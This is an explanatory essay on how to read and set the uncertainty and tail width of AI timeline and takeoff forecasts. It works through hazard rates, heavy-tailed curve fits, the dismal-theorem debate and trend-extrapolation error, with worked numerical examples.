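# Setting Uncertainty and Tail Width in Forecasts of AI Timelines and Takeoff

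## What a timeline or takeoff forecast states

AI timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as matching human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff forecasts estimate how fast AI will improve after it reaches such a level. Both matter to anyone judging how soon a law, research programme or career change must produce results.

Early forecasts were often a single year. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Forecasters now more often give a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of dates. A distribution shows the spread of a forecast, which a single date leaves out. Two people with the same median date may still disagree about what to do because one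 sees a 20% chance of arrival within two years and the other sees 2%.

### Reading one distribution

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, published a probability distribution for the arrival date of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord used it as an example in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay arguing that everyone's distribution should be wide because experts disagree. Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, so the numbers below illustrate how such a forecast works, not his current view.

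One can draw a distribution as a density curve or a cumulative curve. The density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. The cumulative curve, F(t), gives the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t, so it never falls. The 10th percentile is the date at which F(t) reaches 10%, and the median is the 50th percentile. The mode is the date at which the density curve peaks. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 20% chance of a date outside it.

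Kokotajlo's probability density peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some date after 2050. The peak comes so long before the end of the interval because the distribution is right-skewed, meaning it rises steeply to its peak and falls slowly after it. Forethought also gives the same distribution by US presidential term. The last two columns here are calculated from the first.

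| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Chance of arrival in the period, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | | |

The final column is a coarse version of the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate is f(t)/(1 − F(t)), where f is the density. If Kokotajlo's hazard is spread evenly within each period, it is roughly 10% a year until 2029, 15% a year until 2033 and 10% a year after that. So if the milestone has not arrived by January 2033, this distribution implies that it is more likely than not to take at least another four years. Looking at the hazard is often the easiest way to check whether a forecaster really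 believes the shape they have drawn. A falling hazard means that a long wait is evidence of some obstacle that will make the wait even longer.

The mean, or probability-weighted average date, is the least helpful summary here. Suppose the probability in the first three periods falls at 2028, 2031 and 2035. If the remaining 24% averages 2050, the mean is about 2035. If it averages 2100, the mean is about 2047, though the median is the same. A forecast that gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean.

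No other single year summarizes the forecast much better. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo thought the milestone would probably miss that date. The median of 2030 was about four years away, and Ord complains that nearly everyone hears "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance of less than one year and a 10% chance of more than 25. Someone who plans for the most likely presidential term has a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord imagines a policymaker replying that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen. That is closer to the forecast than "2030" is, though it slightly understates the distribution, which includes the strong claim of a 63% chance by January 2033.

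Confusing these summaries has already led newspapers to misreport a forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model, several newspapers reported a large delay. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the newspapers had compared the old mode with the new model's output at median parameters. They had also mistaken the website's default settings, which were those of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, for Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's actual median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

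"Output at median parameters" can differ greatly from the median output. Suppose a milestone needs two steps in sequence, and each takes 1, 2 or 10 years with equal probability, independently of the other. The median for each step is 2 years, so using median parameters gives a total of 4 years. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years, and their median is 11.

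### The milestone is part of the forecast

A distribution over arrival dates can be interpreted only if the milestone is defined. Four milestones from the AI Futures Project recur in the literature. Each has a plain meaning and a stricter test, and most of the tests concern what the AI could do if it were placed in the present day. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.

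| Milestone | Plain meaning | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than AI for coding | On 5% of the lab's computing power, AI alone is as productive as the human coders without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A lab would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones | On 1% of the computing power, AI equals the research taste of a staff made up entirely of top researchers; it must also be an AC |
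| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work | With a large technology company's resources and three months' preparation, AI could fully automate 95% of US remote-work jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI does those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

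Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution was for TED-AI. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update followed an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

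The choice of milestone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and point out that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. They do not think definitions explain all the disagreement, though, because people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

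Forecasts of different milestones can't be compared directly by their widths, any more than by their medians. The date of a later milestone is the date of an earlier one plus the gap between them, so its spread depends on the uncertainty in both. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 years for the date of AC and 3 years for the gap from AC to TED-AI. If the two are independent, the standard deviation for the date of TED-AI is √(4² + 3²) = 5 years. If later arrival of AC tends to go with a longer gap (a correlation of 0.5), it is about 6.1 years. If later arrival tends to go with a shorter gap (a correlation of −0.5), it is about 3.6 years, which is narrower than the forecast for AC itself. The correlation could plausibly have either sign. In the AI Futures Model, earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff, but Kokotajlo has wondered whether the reverse might hold, because far more computing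 power would already exist if AC arrived late.

Where the milestone is the same, widths become informative. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave percentiles for AC in August:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | about 3 years |
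| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | about 43 years |

The three colleagues used the same model and disagree mostly about the late tail. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

Kokotajlo's interval for AC spans three years, while his earlier interval for TED-AI spanned more than 23, but he said he was only slightly more confident, because three methods of estimation had given similar dates. The intervals also differ because AC is an easier milestone and the August figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project admitted in the same update that it had not been clear about this assumption before, and that some of its forecasters had assumed no government slowdown while its written materials implied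 the opposite. Forecasts that make this assumption leave out the probability that a treaty or licensing law delays AC. A forecast of when AC will actually arrive has to include that probability, mostly on later dates.

### Takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast is a probability distribution over a duration or a growth rate, usually measured from a first milestone. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow AC within one year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, leaving 40% for longer gaps. His median gap was therefore between one and three years. These probabilities are the same whether AC arrives in 2028 or 2048, unless the forecaster thinks takeoff speed is correlated with AC's arrival date.

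Authors measure takeoff from different starting points. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the time to AC or SAR as timelines and the time from SAR to ASI as takeoff. Lifland measures takeoff from AC, which adds the time from AC to SAR. A takeoff that lasts one year by METR's definition could easily last two years by Lifland's.

The quantity is a duration, so it cannot be negative. Forecasters sometimes adjust its tails by hand, as Brendan Halstead did in August for the gap from AC to TED-AI. He thought the model made long takeoffs too likely because it ignored AI's help in designing and making hardware, so he capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal chance. That halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years to a quarter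 of its previous value. He also worried about delays that no equation captures, so he imposed a six-month minimum with 25% probability.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The equivalent measure for intervals is coverage, the share of intervals that turn out to contain the true value. Good 80% intervals should have coverage near 80%; if only half contain the true value, they were too narrow. Measuring coverage takes many cases, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals has a 12% chance that six or fewer will contain the true value. TED-AI will arrive at most once, so its date alone cannot establish whether Kokotajlo's interval was the right width. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field.

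Calibration is not enough, because a forecaster can get it cheaply by being vague. Scoring rules also reward being definite when one is right. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take Kokotajlo's 27% for TED-AI by 2028 and a bolder rival's 60%:

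- If it arrives by then, 27% scores (1 − 0.27)² = 0.53 and 60% scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16.
- If it does not, 27% scores 0.27² = 0.07 and 60% scores 0.60² = 0.36.

The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 27% expects a score of 0.197 from stating 27%, 0.27 from stating zero and 0.306 from stating 60%. To score a whole distribution, one can apply the rule to the probability of arrival by each of a series of dates and add up the scores. One can score the early dates within a few years but must wait decades to score the late tail.

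### Where the spread comes from

Three kinds of uncertainty widen a forecast. Chance events, such as a war that interrupts the supply of chips or an idea that somebody happens to have two years early, would remain unpredictable even if one had the right model with the right numbers in it. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the numbers inside the model, such as a growth rate. Model uncertainty is not knowing whether the model has the right structure.

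Random variation tends to average out over many steps, but an error in a parameter accumulates. Suppose AI must double some measured ability eight more times, at six months per doubling, for a total of four years. If individual doublings vary at random by about two months, quick ones partly cancel slow ones, and the total varies by only about six months (2 × √8). If the six-month average is itself wrong by two months, every doubling is off in the same direction, and the total is off by sixteen months.

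A forecast date can depend heavily on one uncertain parameter. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon get easier or harder. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR noted that changing this parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder (AC) milestone from 2028 to 2049, and doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

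Models have no similar setting for model uncertainty, so forecasters mostly add it by judgement. In December 2025 Lifland moved his AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. In August Halstead listed several things the model omits and wrote that its probability of nearly 90% for AC by January 2035 "feels too confident". He reduced it to 80%, which roughly doubled the chance of a later date.

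## How a distribution's tail is set by its shape and by uncertain rates

Halstead's adjustment moved about a tenth of his distribution for AC past January 2035, but did not determine how far past. That tenth could be spread over the following decade or over two centuries. These are very different forecasts, but they can have the same 10th percentile and median.

### What makes a tail heavy

Let S(t) = 1 − F(t), the chance that the milestone has still not arrived after t years. The late tail is heavy if S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(μt) × S(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive μ. The exponential is a natural dividing line because its hazard rate is constant. The average hazard between now and year t is −ln S(t)/t, and in all the families compared below, the tail is heavy exactly when this average falls to zero as t increases.

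Skew is a separate property from tail heaviness. The exponential distribution is strongly right-skewed, but its tail is not heavy. The Student t, a bell-shaped curve used for small samples, is symmetric and has heavy tails on both sides. A large variance doesn't make a tail heavy either. A forecast that spreads arrival evenly over the next 1,000 years has a standard deviation of 289 years but puts no probability after year 1,000. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the waiting time is normal) with a median of five years and a standard deviation of about two years has a heavy tail, yet its chance of a wait over 50 years is less than one in 100 million. Whether a tail is heavy depends only on how probability falls off as waits grow without limit, so a forecaster still has to check how much probability lies at the dates that matter.

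Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, count at least three main definitions of the term in use. In climate economics, Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses the test above, under which the log-normal is fat-tailed. Others reserve the term for power laws, whose tails fall as a fixed power of t. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) classes the gamma as light-tailed, the log-normal as heavy-tailed but thinner than a power law, and the Pareto as a power law. The log-logistic resembles the log-normal near its centre but has a power-law tail.

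| Family | S(t) for large t | Hazard rate for large t | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (shape k, scale θ) | proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) | levels off at 1/θ | finite |
| Log-normal (median m, log-scale spread σ) | roughly e^(−(ln(t/m))²/2σ²) | falls to zero, a little more slowly than 1/t | finite |
| Log-logistic (median m, exponent β) | (m/t)^β | β/t | infinite if β ≤ 1 |
| Pareto (minimum t₀, exponent α) | (t₀/t)^α | α/t | infinite if α ≤ 1 |

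With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the expected further wait is ten years, however long one has already waited. For the heavy-tailed families here, it eventually grows without limit the longer one has waited. Cooke and colleagues compare heights with hurricane damage. Heights are thin-tailed, so if the tallest person you have met is two metres tall, the next person to break that record will be only slightly taller. Hurricane damage is fat-tailed. The costliest US hurricane before 2005 did $41.5 billion of damage, and the one that broke its record did $91 billion.

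### Fitting the tail to Ord's early percentiles

Ord's Forethought essay gives his own distribution for the arrival of AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, twelve years after he wrote, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Suppose he had given only the 10% point at 3 years and the median at 12, and someone else had estimated the rest by fitting a standard curve.

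For the log-normal, the 10th percentile (3 years) and the median (12 years) are ln(12/3) = 1.386 apart on the log scale. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.28 standard deviations below its median, so σ = 1.386/1.28 = 1.08. The 90th percentile lies the same distance above the median on the log scale, at 12 × 4 = 48 years. A wait of 100 years is ln(100/12)/1.08 = 1.96 standard deviations above the median, so the chance of a longer wait is 2.5%.

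For the log-logistic, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/12)^β). A 10% chance by 3 years requires 4^β = 9, so β = 1.585. The 90th percentile is again 48 years, because this family is also symmetric on the log scale, but the chance of more than 100 years is 1/(1 + 8.33^1.585) = 3.4%. Solving numerically for the gamma gives a shape of about 1.52 and a scale of about 10 years. The Pareto requires an exponent of 0.42 and a minimum wait of 2.3 years.

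| Curve through 10% at 3 years and 50% at 12 | Chance within 5 years | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 19% | 32 years | 0.02% |
| Log-normal | 21% | 48 years | 2.5% |
| Log-logistic | 20% | 48 years | 3.4% |
| Pareto | 28% | about 530 years | 20% |
| Ord's stated numbers | about 20% | about 100 years | 10% |

Ord separately puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5, which serves as a check on the fits. The gamma, log-normal and log-logistic all pass this check. They are practically indistinguishable on everything Ord said about the next twelve years, but their probabilities of a wait beyond a century differ by a factor of up to 190. The gamma makes such a wait more than 500 times less likely than Ord does. The Pareto makes it more likely than Ord does, and also rules out arrival in the first 2.3 years, which Ord does not.

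This is partly because two percentiles fix both parameters of a two-parameter family. The rest of the curve then depends on the choice of family, which the forecaster may have made because the software offered it. In both the log-normal and the log-logistic, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median must equal the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Ord's ratios are 8.3 and 4, so neither family can match all three of Ord's percentiles. Another reason is that the chance of arrival within a few years depends mostly on whether current trends continue, while the chance of a wait beyond a century depends on obstacles that nobody has identified yet, so a forecaster can revise one without changing the other.

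The fitted curves also imply different remaining waits after a long delay. All but the Pareto make a 48-year wait fairly unlikely, but if it happened, the median further wait would be seven or eight years under the gamma, 23 under the log-normal and 29 under the log-logistic. A forecaster who finds eight years absurdly short after nearly half a century of failure has a reason to reject the gamma, however well it fits the early percentiles.

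Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, ran a similar comparison for global warming, using an exponential and a Pareto distribution that both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The exponential gives a 0.67% chance of warming above 10°C and a 0.0045% chance above 20°C, while the Pareto gives 4.1% and 1.7%. But the exponential gives a higher chance of warming above 2°C, 36% compared with the Pareto's 23%. So a heavy tail need not make a forecast more pessimistic overall, since more probability in the tail means less elsewhere. Pindyck knew of no data that could test which distribution was right.

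For AI timelines, the practical remedy is to ask for the late percentiles directly and use a curve flexible enough to fit them. One option is a log-normal with a different spread on each side of the median, 1.08 below and 1.65 above in Ord's case. Another is to assign some probability to "never".

### Dividing a distance by an uncertain rate

Many timeline models estimate how far AI has to go and divide by its rate of progress. Suppose some measured ability must double seven more times, and the forecaster believes the rate r is constant and considers every value between 0 and 0.5 doublings a month equally likely. The wait is then T = 7/r months.

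The wait exceeds t months when r is below 7/t. Since r is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the probability of this is (7/t)/0.5 = 14/t for any t above 14 months, which is the wait at the fastest possible rate. A uniform distribution for the rate therefore gives the wait a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The median wait is 28 months, the 90th percentile is 140 months, and the 99th is 1,400 months, or nearly 117 years.

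Its mean is infinite. Waits of up to 100 years contribute 62 months to the average, waits between 100 and 1,000 years contribute another 32 months, and each further tenfold extension of the range adds 32 more. Cooke and colleagues suggest demonstrating this on a computer by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, taking their reciprocals and keeping a running average. The average drifts upwards as the draws accumulate, and an unwary analyst could mistake the drift for a trend over time. The same thing happens in a timeline simulation. Running it for longer will not make the mean converge, so the percentiles are the numbers to report.

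Forecasters could express much the same ignorance through the doubling time, 1/r. The three versions below have the same median. The log-normal also matches the first version's 10th percentile, and the last version has the same 14-month minimum wait as the first.

| Assumption | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate uniform from 0 to 0.5 doublings a month | 16 months | 28 months | 140 months | 1,400 months | infinite |
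| Doubling time log-normal, median 4 months | 16 months | 28 months | 50 months | 81 months | 31 months |
| Doubling time uniform from 2 to 6 months | 17 months | 28 months | 39 months | 42 months | 28 months |

No distribution can be uniform over both the rate and the doubling time, so a uniform distribution is not a neutral way to admit ignorance. The uniform-rate and log-normal versions differ almost entirely in how much probability they put near a rate of zero. The uniform rate implies a 10% chance that a doubling takes more than 20 months and a 1% chance that it takes more than 16 years. The log-normal implies only about a 0.02% chance that it takes more than 20 months. Few people have intuitions about the 99th percentile of an arrival date, but most forecasters could say whether a doubling has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 20 months. If they can justify a floor of 0.05 doublings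 a month, the longest possible wait falls to 140 months and the heavy tail disappears.

A normal distribution on the rate produces the same 1/t tail, but it also allows negative rates, at which the milestone never arrives. With a mean of 0.25 doublings a month and a standard deviation of 0.15, the chance of a negative rate is 5%. If code discards those draws without warning, the forecast omits the slowest outcomes.

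The calculation assumes that the current rate never changes, so the chance of waiting more than five years is 14/60, or 23%. If a new rate were drawn from the same range every year, the chance would be 1.8%, because slow years would mostly be followed by faster ones. The century-long tail therefore reflects a belief that progress might stay slow. A forecaster who only thinks that progress could stall for a year or two shouldn't use it.

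Climate scientists have the same problem of a denominator near zero. Weitzman cites a model in which doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 1.2/(1 − g) °C of warming, where g measures how strongly warming feeds on itself. If g is normally distributed, warming has a heavy tail. At g = 0.88 the warming is 10°C. By one estimate, gases released from soils add 0.067 to g, which would raise the warming to 22.6°C. Some models of self-improving AI have a 1/t tail for a related reason.

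### Unknown hazards and "never"

Uncertainty about a hazard rate has a similar effect. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 20% a year, because the remaining problems are easy, or 2% a year, because they are hard.

| Years without arrival | Probability that the problems are easy | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% a year |
| 5 | 29% | 7.2% a year |
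| 10 | 14% | 4.6% a year |
| 20 | 3% | 2.5% a year |

The average hazard falls even though the hazard does not fall under either hypothesis, because each year without the milestone is evidence that the problems are hard. At any moment, the average falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazard across the hypotheses that remain plausible. If the hazard rises within each hypothesis, perhaps because computing power keeps growing, the average changes at a rate equal to the mean of those increases minus the variance. A forecast's hazard can therefore rise for a few years and then fall, as Kokotajlo's did, even if the forecaster does not expect progress to slow.

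With only two hypotheses, the average hazard settles at 2% a year, so the tail is not heavy. It becomes heavy when the possible hazards extend to zero. Suppose the unknown hazard has an exponential distribution with a mean of 10% a year. Averaging e^(−ht) over all values of h gives S(t) = 10/(10 + t), which has a median of 10 years, a 90th percentile of 90 years and an infinite mean. If the hazard were known to be exactly 10%, the median would be 7 years and the 90th percentile 23. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore adds three years to the median and 67 years to the 90th percentile. This S(t) is a Pareto curve shifted to start at zero, the form that Pindyck used for temperatures.

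The hypothesis that the milestone never arrives has a hazard of exactly zero. The easiest way to include it is to give it a probability w, then state a separate distribution for the date if the milestone does arrive, with survival function S₀(t). The combined survival function is S(t) = w + (1 − w) × S₀(t). Percentile p of the combined forecast is percentile p/(1 − w) of the conditional one, and it exists only if p is below 1 − w. A forecaster who gives "never" a 15% chance therefore has no 90th percentile, and should say so instead of entering a distant year.

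The median date given that a milestone arrives can be much earlier than the unconditional median. If the log-normal fitted to Ord's first two percentiles describes the date given arrival, a 30% chance of "never" moves the median from 12 years to 22. An 8% chance of "never" comes surprisingly close to Ord's actual numbers, with a 10th percentile of 3.2 years, a median of 13.5 and a 90th percentile of about 107. The early percentiles hardly change, but the chance of waiting more than a century is 10%, four times what the log-normal alone gives. If the milestone had not arrived after 48 years, someone with this forecast would raise their probability of "never" from 8% to 47%.

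### An unknown variance and the dismal theorem

The best-known argument that unknown parameters fatten tails comes from Weitzman's work on climate change. He considered Y, the logarithm of future consumption (after subtracting climate damage) relative to today's. Suppose Y is normal with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s, to be estimated from n observations. Weitzman used a prior over s proportional to s^(−k) because any prior that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement must have this form.

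The observations turn the prior into a distribution over the possible values of s. Averaging the normal curves over these values gives a Student t forecast for Y. Far from the mean, its density falls as the inverse power n + k of the distance, whereas a normal density falls faster than any exponential. The large, improbable values of s contribute almost all the probability of extreme outcomes. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance of a result more than two estimated standard deviations above the mean rises from 2.3% under a normal distribution to 3.7% under the Student t. For four standard deviations, it rises about fortyfold, from 0.003% to 0.13%.

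Uncertainty about the variance has a modest effect on the percentiles that timeline forecasters usually report. Replacing the normal on the log scale with a Student t based on ten observations, again fitted to Ord's first two percentiles, raises the chance of a wait of more than 100 years from 2.5% to 3.1%. With three observations the chance is 4.4%, still less than half of Ord's 10%. The mean wait becomes infinite in both cases, so an unknown variance is a good reason to distrust averages, but it doesn't by itself produce a tail as heavy as Ord's.

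Weitzman was concerned with the average value of an extra unit of consumption. In the utility function that economists most often use, that value is C^(−η), where C is consumption relative to today's and η measures risk aversion, commonly about 2. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much at 1% of today's consumption as it is now, and its value has no upper limit as C approaches zero. If Y is the logarithm of C, the value is e^(−ηY). Its average is finite if Y is normal and infinite if Y is a Student t, because the value grows exponentially in the bad tail while the probability shrinks only as a power. Taken literally, the infinite average implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce emissions, which Pindyck notes hardly anyone would accept.

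Weitzman's formal "dismal theorem" puts a floor under consumption, tied to the value that people place on the survival of civilization. For any finite amount of data, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as that value rises. More data help if the floor stays fixed, but no finite amount keeps the expected value bounded across all possible floors.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), develops the objection and identifies the theorem's two central assumptions, that the value of extra consumption has no upper bound and that the uncertain quantity has none either.

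He argued against unbounded value by imagining an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should pay that sum however small the chance of impact, even at 10^(−1,000,000). People tolerate tiny risks of death, so their aversion must be finite. He also argued against an unbounded prior, because scientists know more than a blank prior assumes. He used 400,000 years of ice-core data to derive a ceiling of about 12°C for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and cited a proof by Christopher Costello and colleagues that such bounds remove the infinity.

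Nordhaus also estimated how heavy the tail of economic disasters has been, using ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if risk aversion exceeds the tail's power exponent by more than 1. His main estimate of the exponent was 4.2, though for the very worst collapses it was about 2.4. At an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show. This is useful evidence about national collapses but less useful for a global one, because most of those countries could still trade with richer neighbours or get aid from them.

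Replying to the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) wrote that he cared more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. He had already conceded in the original paper that a bound or a stricter prior removes the infinity. His objection was that the answer then depends on the bound, which nobody knows how to set. He made a similar point about climate damage. Almost any curve can fit the assumed losses at low temperatures, but the curves differ enormously at high ones, which is the same problem as with Ord's first two percentiles.

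Pindyck's own model, which he built to argue for bounded utility, can be used to test this. He assumed that the value of extra consumption rises with temperature up to a cap and then stays constant. The figures below come from his formulas, with risk aversion set to 2 and the value of extra consumption at today's temperature set to 1.

| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Expected value, exponential | Expected value, Pareto |
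|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 13.0 | 27.6 |

Every value in the table is finite, as the critics said. With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution even justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one, which was Pindyck's main point. But the Pareto value more than triples between the first row and the last, while the exponential value hardly changes after 15°C. Weitzman's complaint was about this kind of dependence on the cap. It remains wherever the tail is heavy and the cap is high and uncertain, even if one drops the assumptions that produce an infinite value, as one reasonably can.

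In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies. But his 2010 draft suggested a practical test, using the example of building codes near an earthquake fault. A planner works out the required distance from the fault for the worst earthquake expected in a century, then in a thousand years, then in ten thousand. If the distance soon stops changing, the far tail doesn't matter to the decision.

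The same test works for a timeline forecast. Ord asks whether it is still worth writing a book, which takes about five years to have an impact. The gamma, log-normal and log-logistic fits all give about a 20% chance that AI arrives first, so he can estimate the loss without settling the shape of the tail. Someone endowing an institution that will be useful only if transformative AI takes more than a century does have to consider the shape. The chance of that is about 1 in 5,700 with the gamma, 1 in 40 with the log-normal and 1 in 10 according to Ord.

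## Extending a measured trend and estimating the error

In the earlier example of seven doublings at an uncertain rate, the forecaster assumed a range of rates. When a trend has several years of measurements, the forecaster can use them to estimate both the rate and the size of the likely error.

### A random walk with drift

Let y_t be the logarithm of some performance measure in year t, so that steady exponential growth is a straight line. The standard model is a random walk with drift:

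y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock n_t. The shocks are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation K. They are also permanent, so a bad year lowers the values in all later years. Fitting a straight line by regression treats deviations as temporary, so the forecaster expects next year's value to be back on the line. If the shocks are permanent, the regression's error bars are too narrow at long range.

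Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes. The average change is (y_t − y_(t−m))/m, because the values in between cancel. Call this estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + μ̂τ, and its error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+τ)

The future shocks are τ independent terms with variance K² each, so they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two contributions add:

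forecast variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 20, the factor for a forecast ten years ahead is 10 + 5 = 15, and most of it comes from future shocks. At forty years it is 40 + 80 = 120, and most of it comes from error in the estimated trend. The two terms are equal at τ = m, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

A timeline forecast needs an error in years, which is roughly the error in the logarithm divided by the drift. A slow trend can therefore give a very uncertain date even if it looks smooth on a chart. In Farmer and Lafond's data for *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, with a shock size of K = 0.24. With twenty years of such data, a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.24 × √15 = 0.93, or about 1.9 years of progress. Solar modules had smaller shocks (K = 0.15) but a drift of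 only 0.10 a year, so the same calculation gives 5.8 years.

K is also an estimate. Because the true variance is unknown, the forecast distribution is a Student t with m − 1 degrees of freedom, as in Weitzman's argument. This multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). The multiplier is 1.12 at m = 20, 2 at m = 5, and infinite at m = 3, since three yearly changes are too few to estimate how volatile a technology is.

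### Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond asked whether real forecast errors grow as the formula predicts. They collected yearly cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, DNA sequencing, solar modules, Japanese beer and many industrial chemicals.

They tested the formula by hindcasting, making forecasts from past dates with only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so they could pool errors from technologies as different as beer and transistors in one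 distribution.

The basic formula predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, a tendency for neighbouring years' shocks to have the same sign. They replaced n_t with v_t + θv_(t−1), where the v terms are independent, so part of one year's shock recurs in the next. For long forecasts based on plenty of data, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They chose θ = 0.63, which gives a multiplier of 1.9. The factors of 15 and 120 in the example above become 27 and 222.

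The value 0.63 was chosen because it matched the observed errors, whereas averaging direct estimates from the individual series gave only 0.25. The match in the overall size of the errors is therefore not independent evidence for the model. But with that single value, the average squared error stayed within the model's 95% band at all twenty forecast distances, though it was at the edge of the band for forecasts one year ahead.

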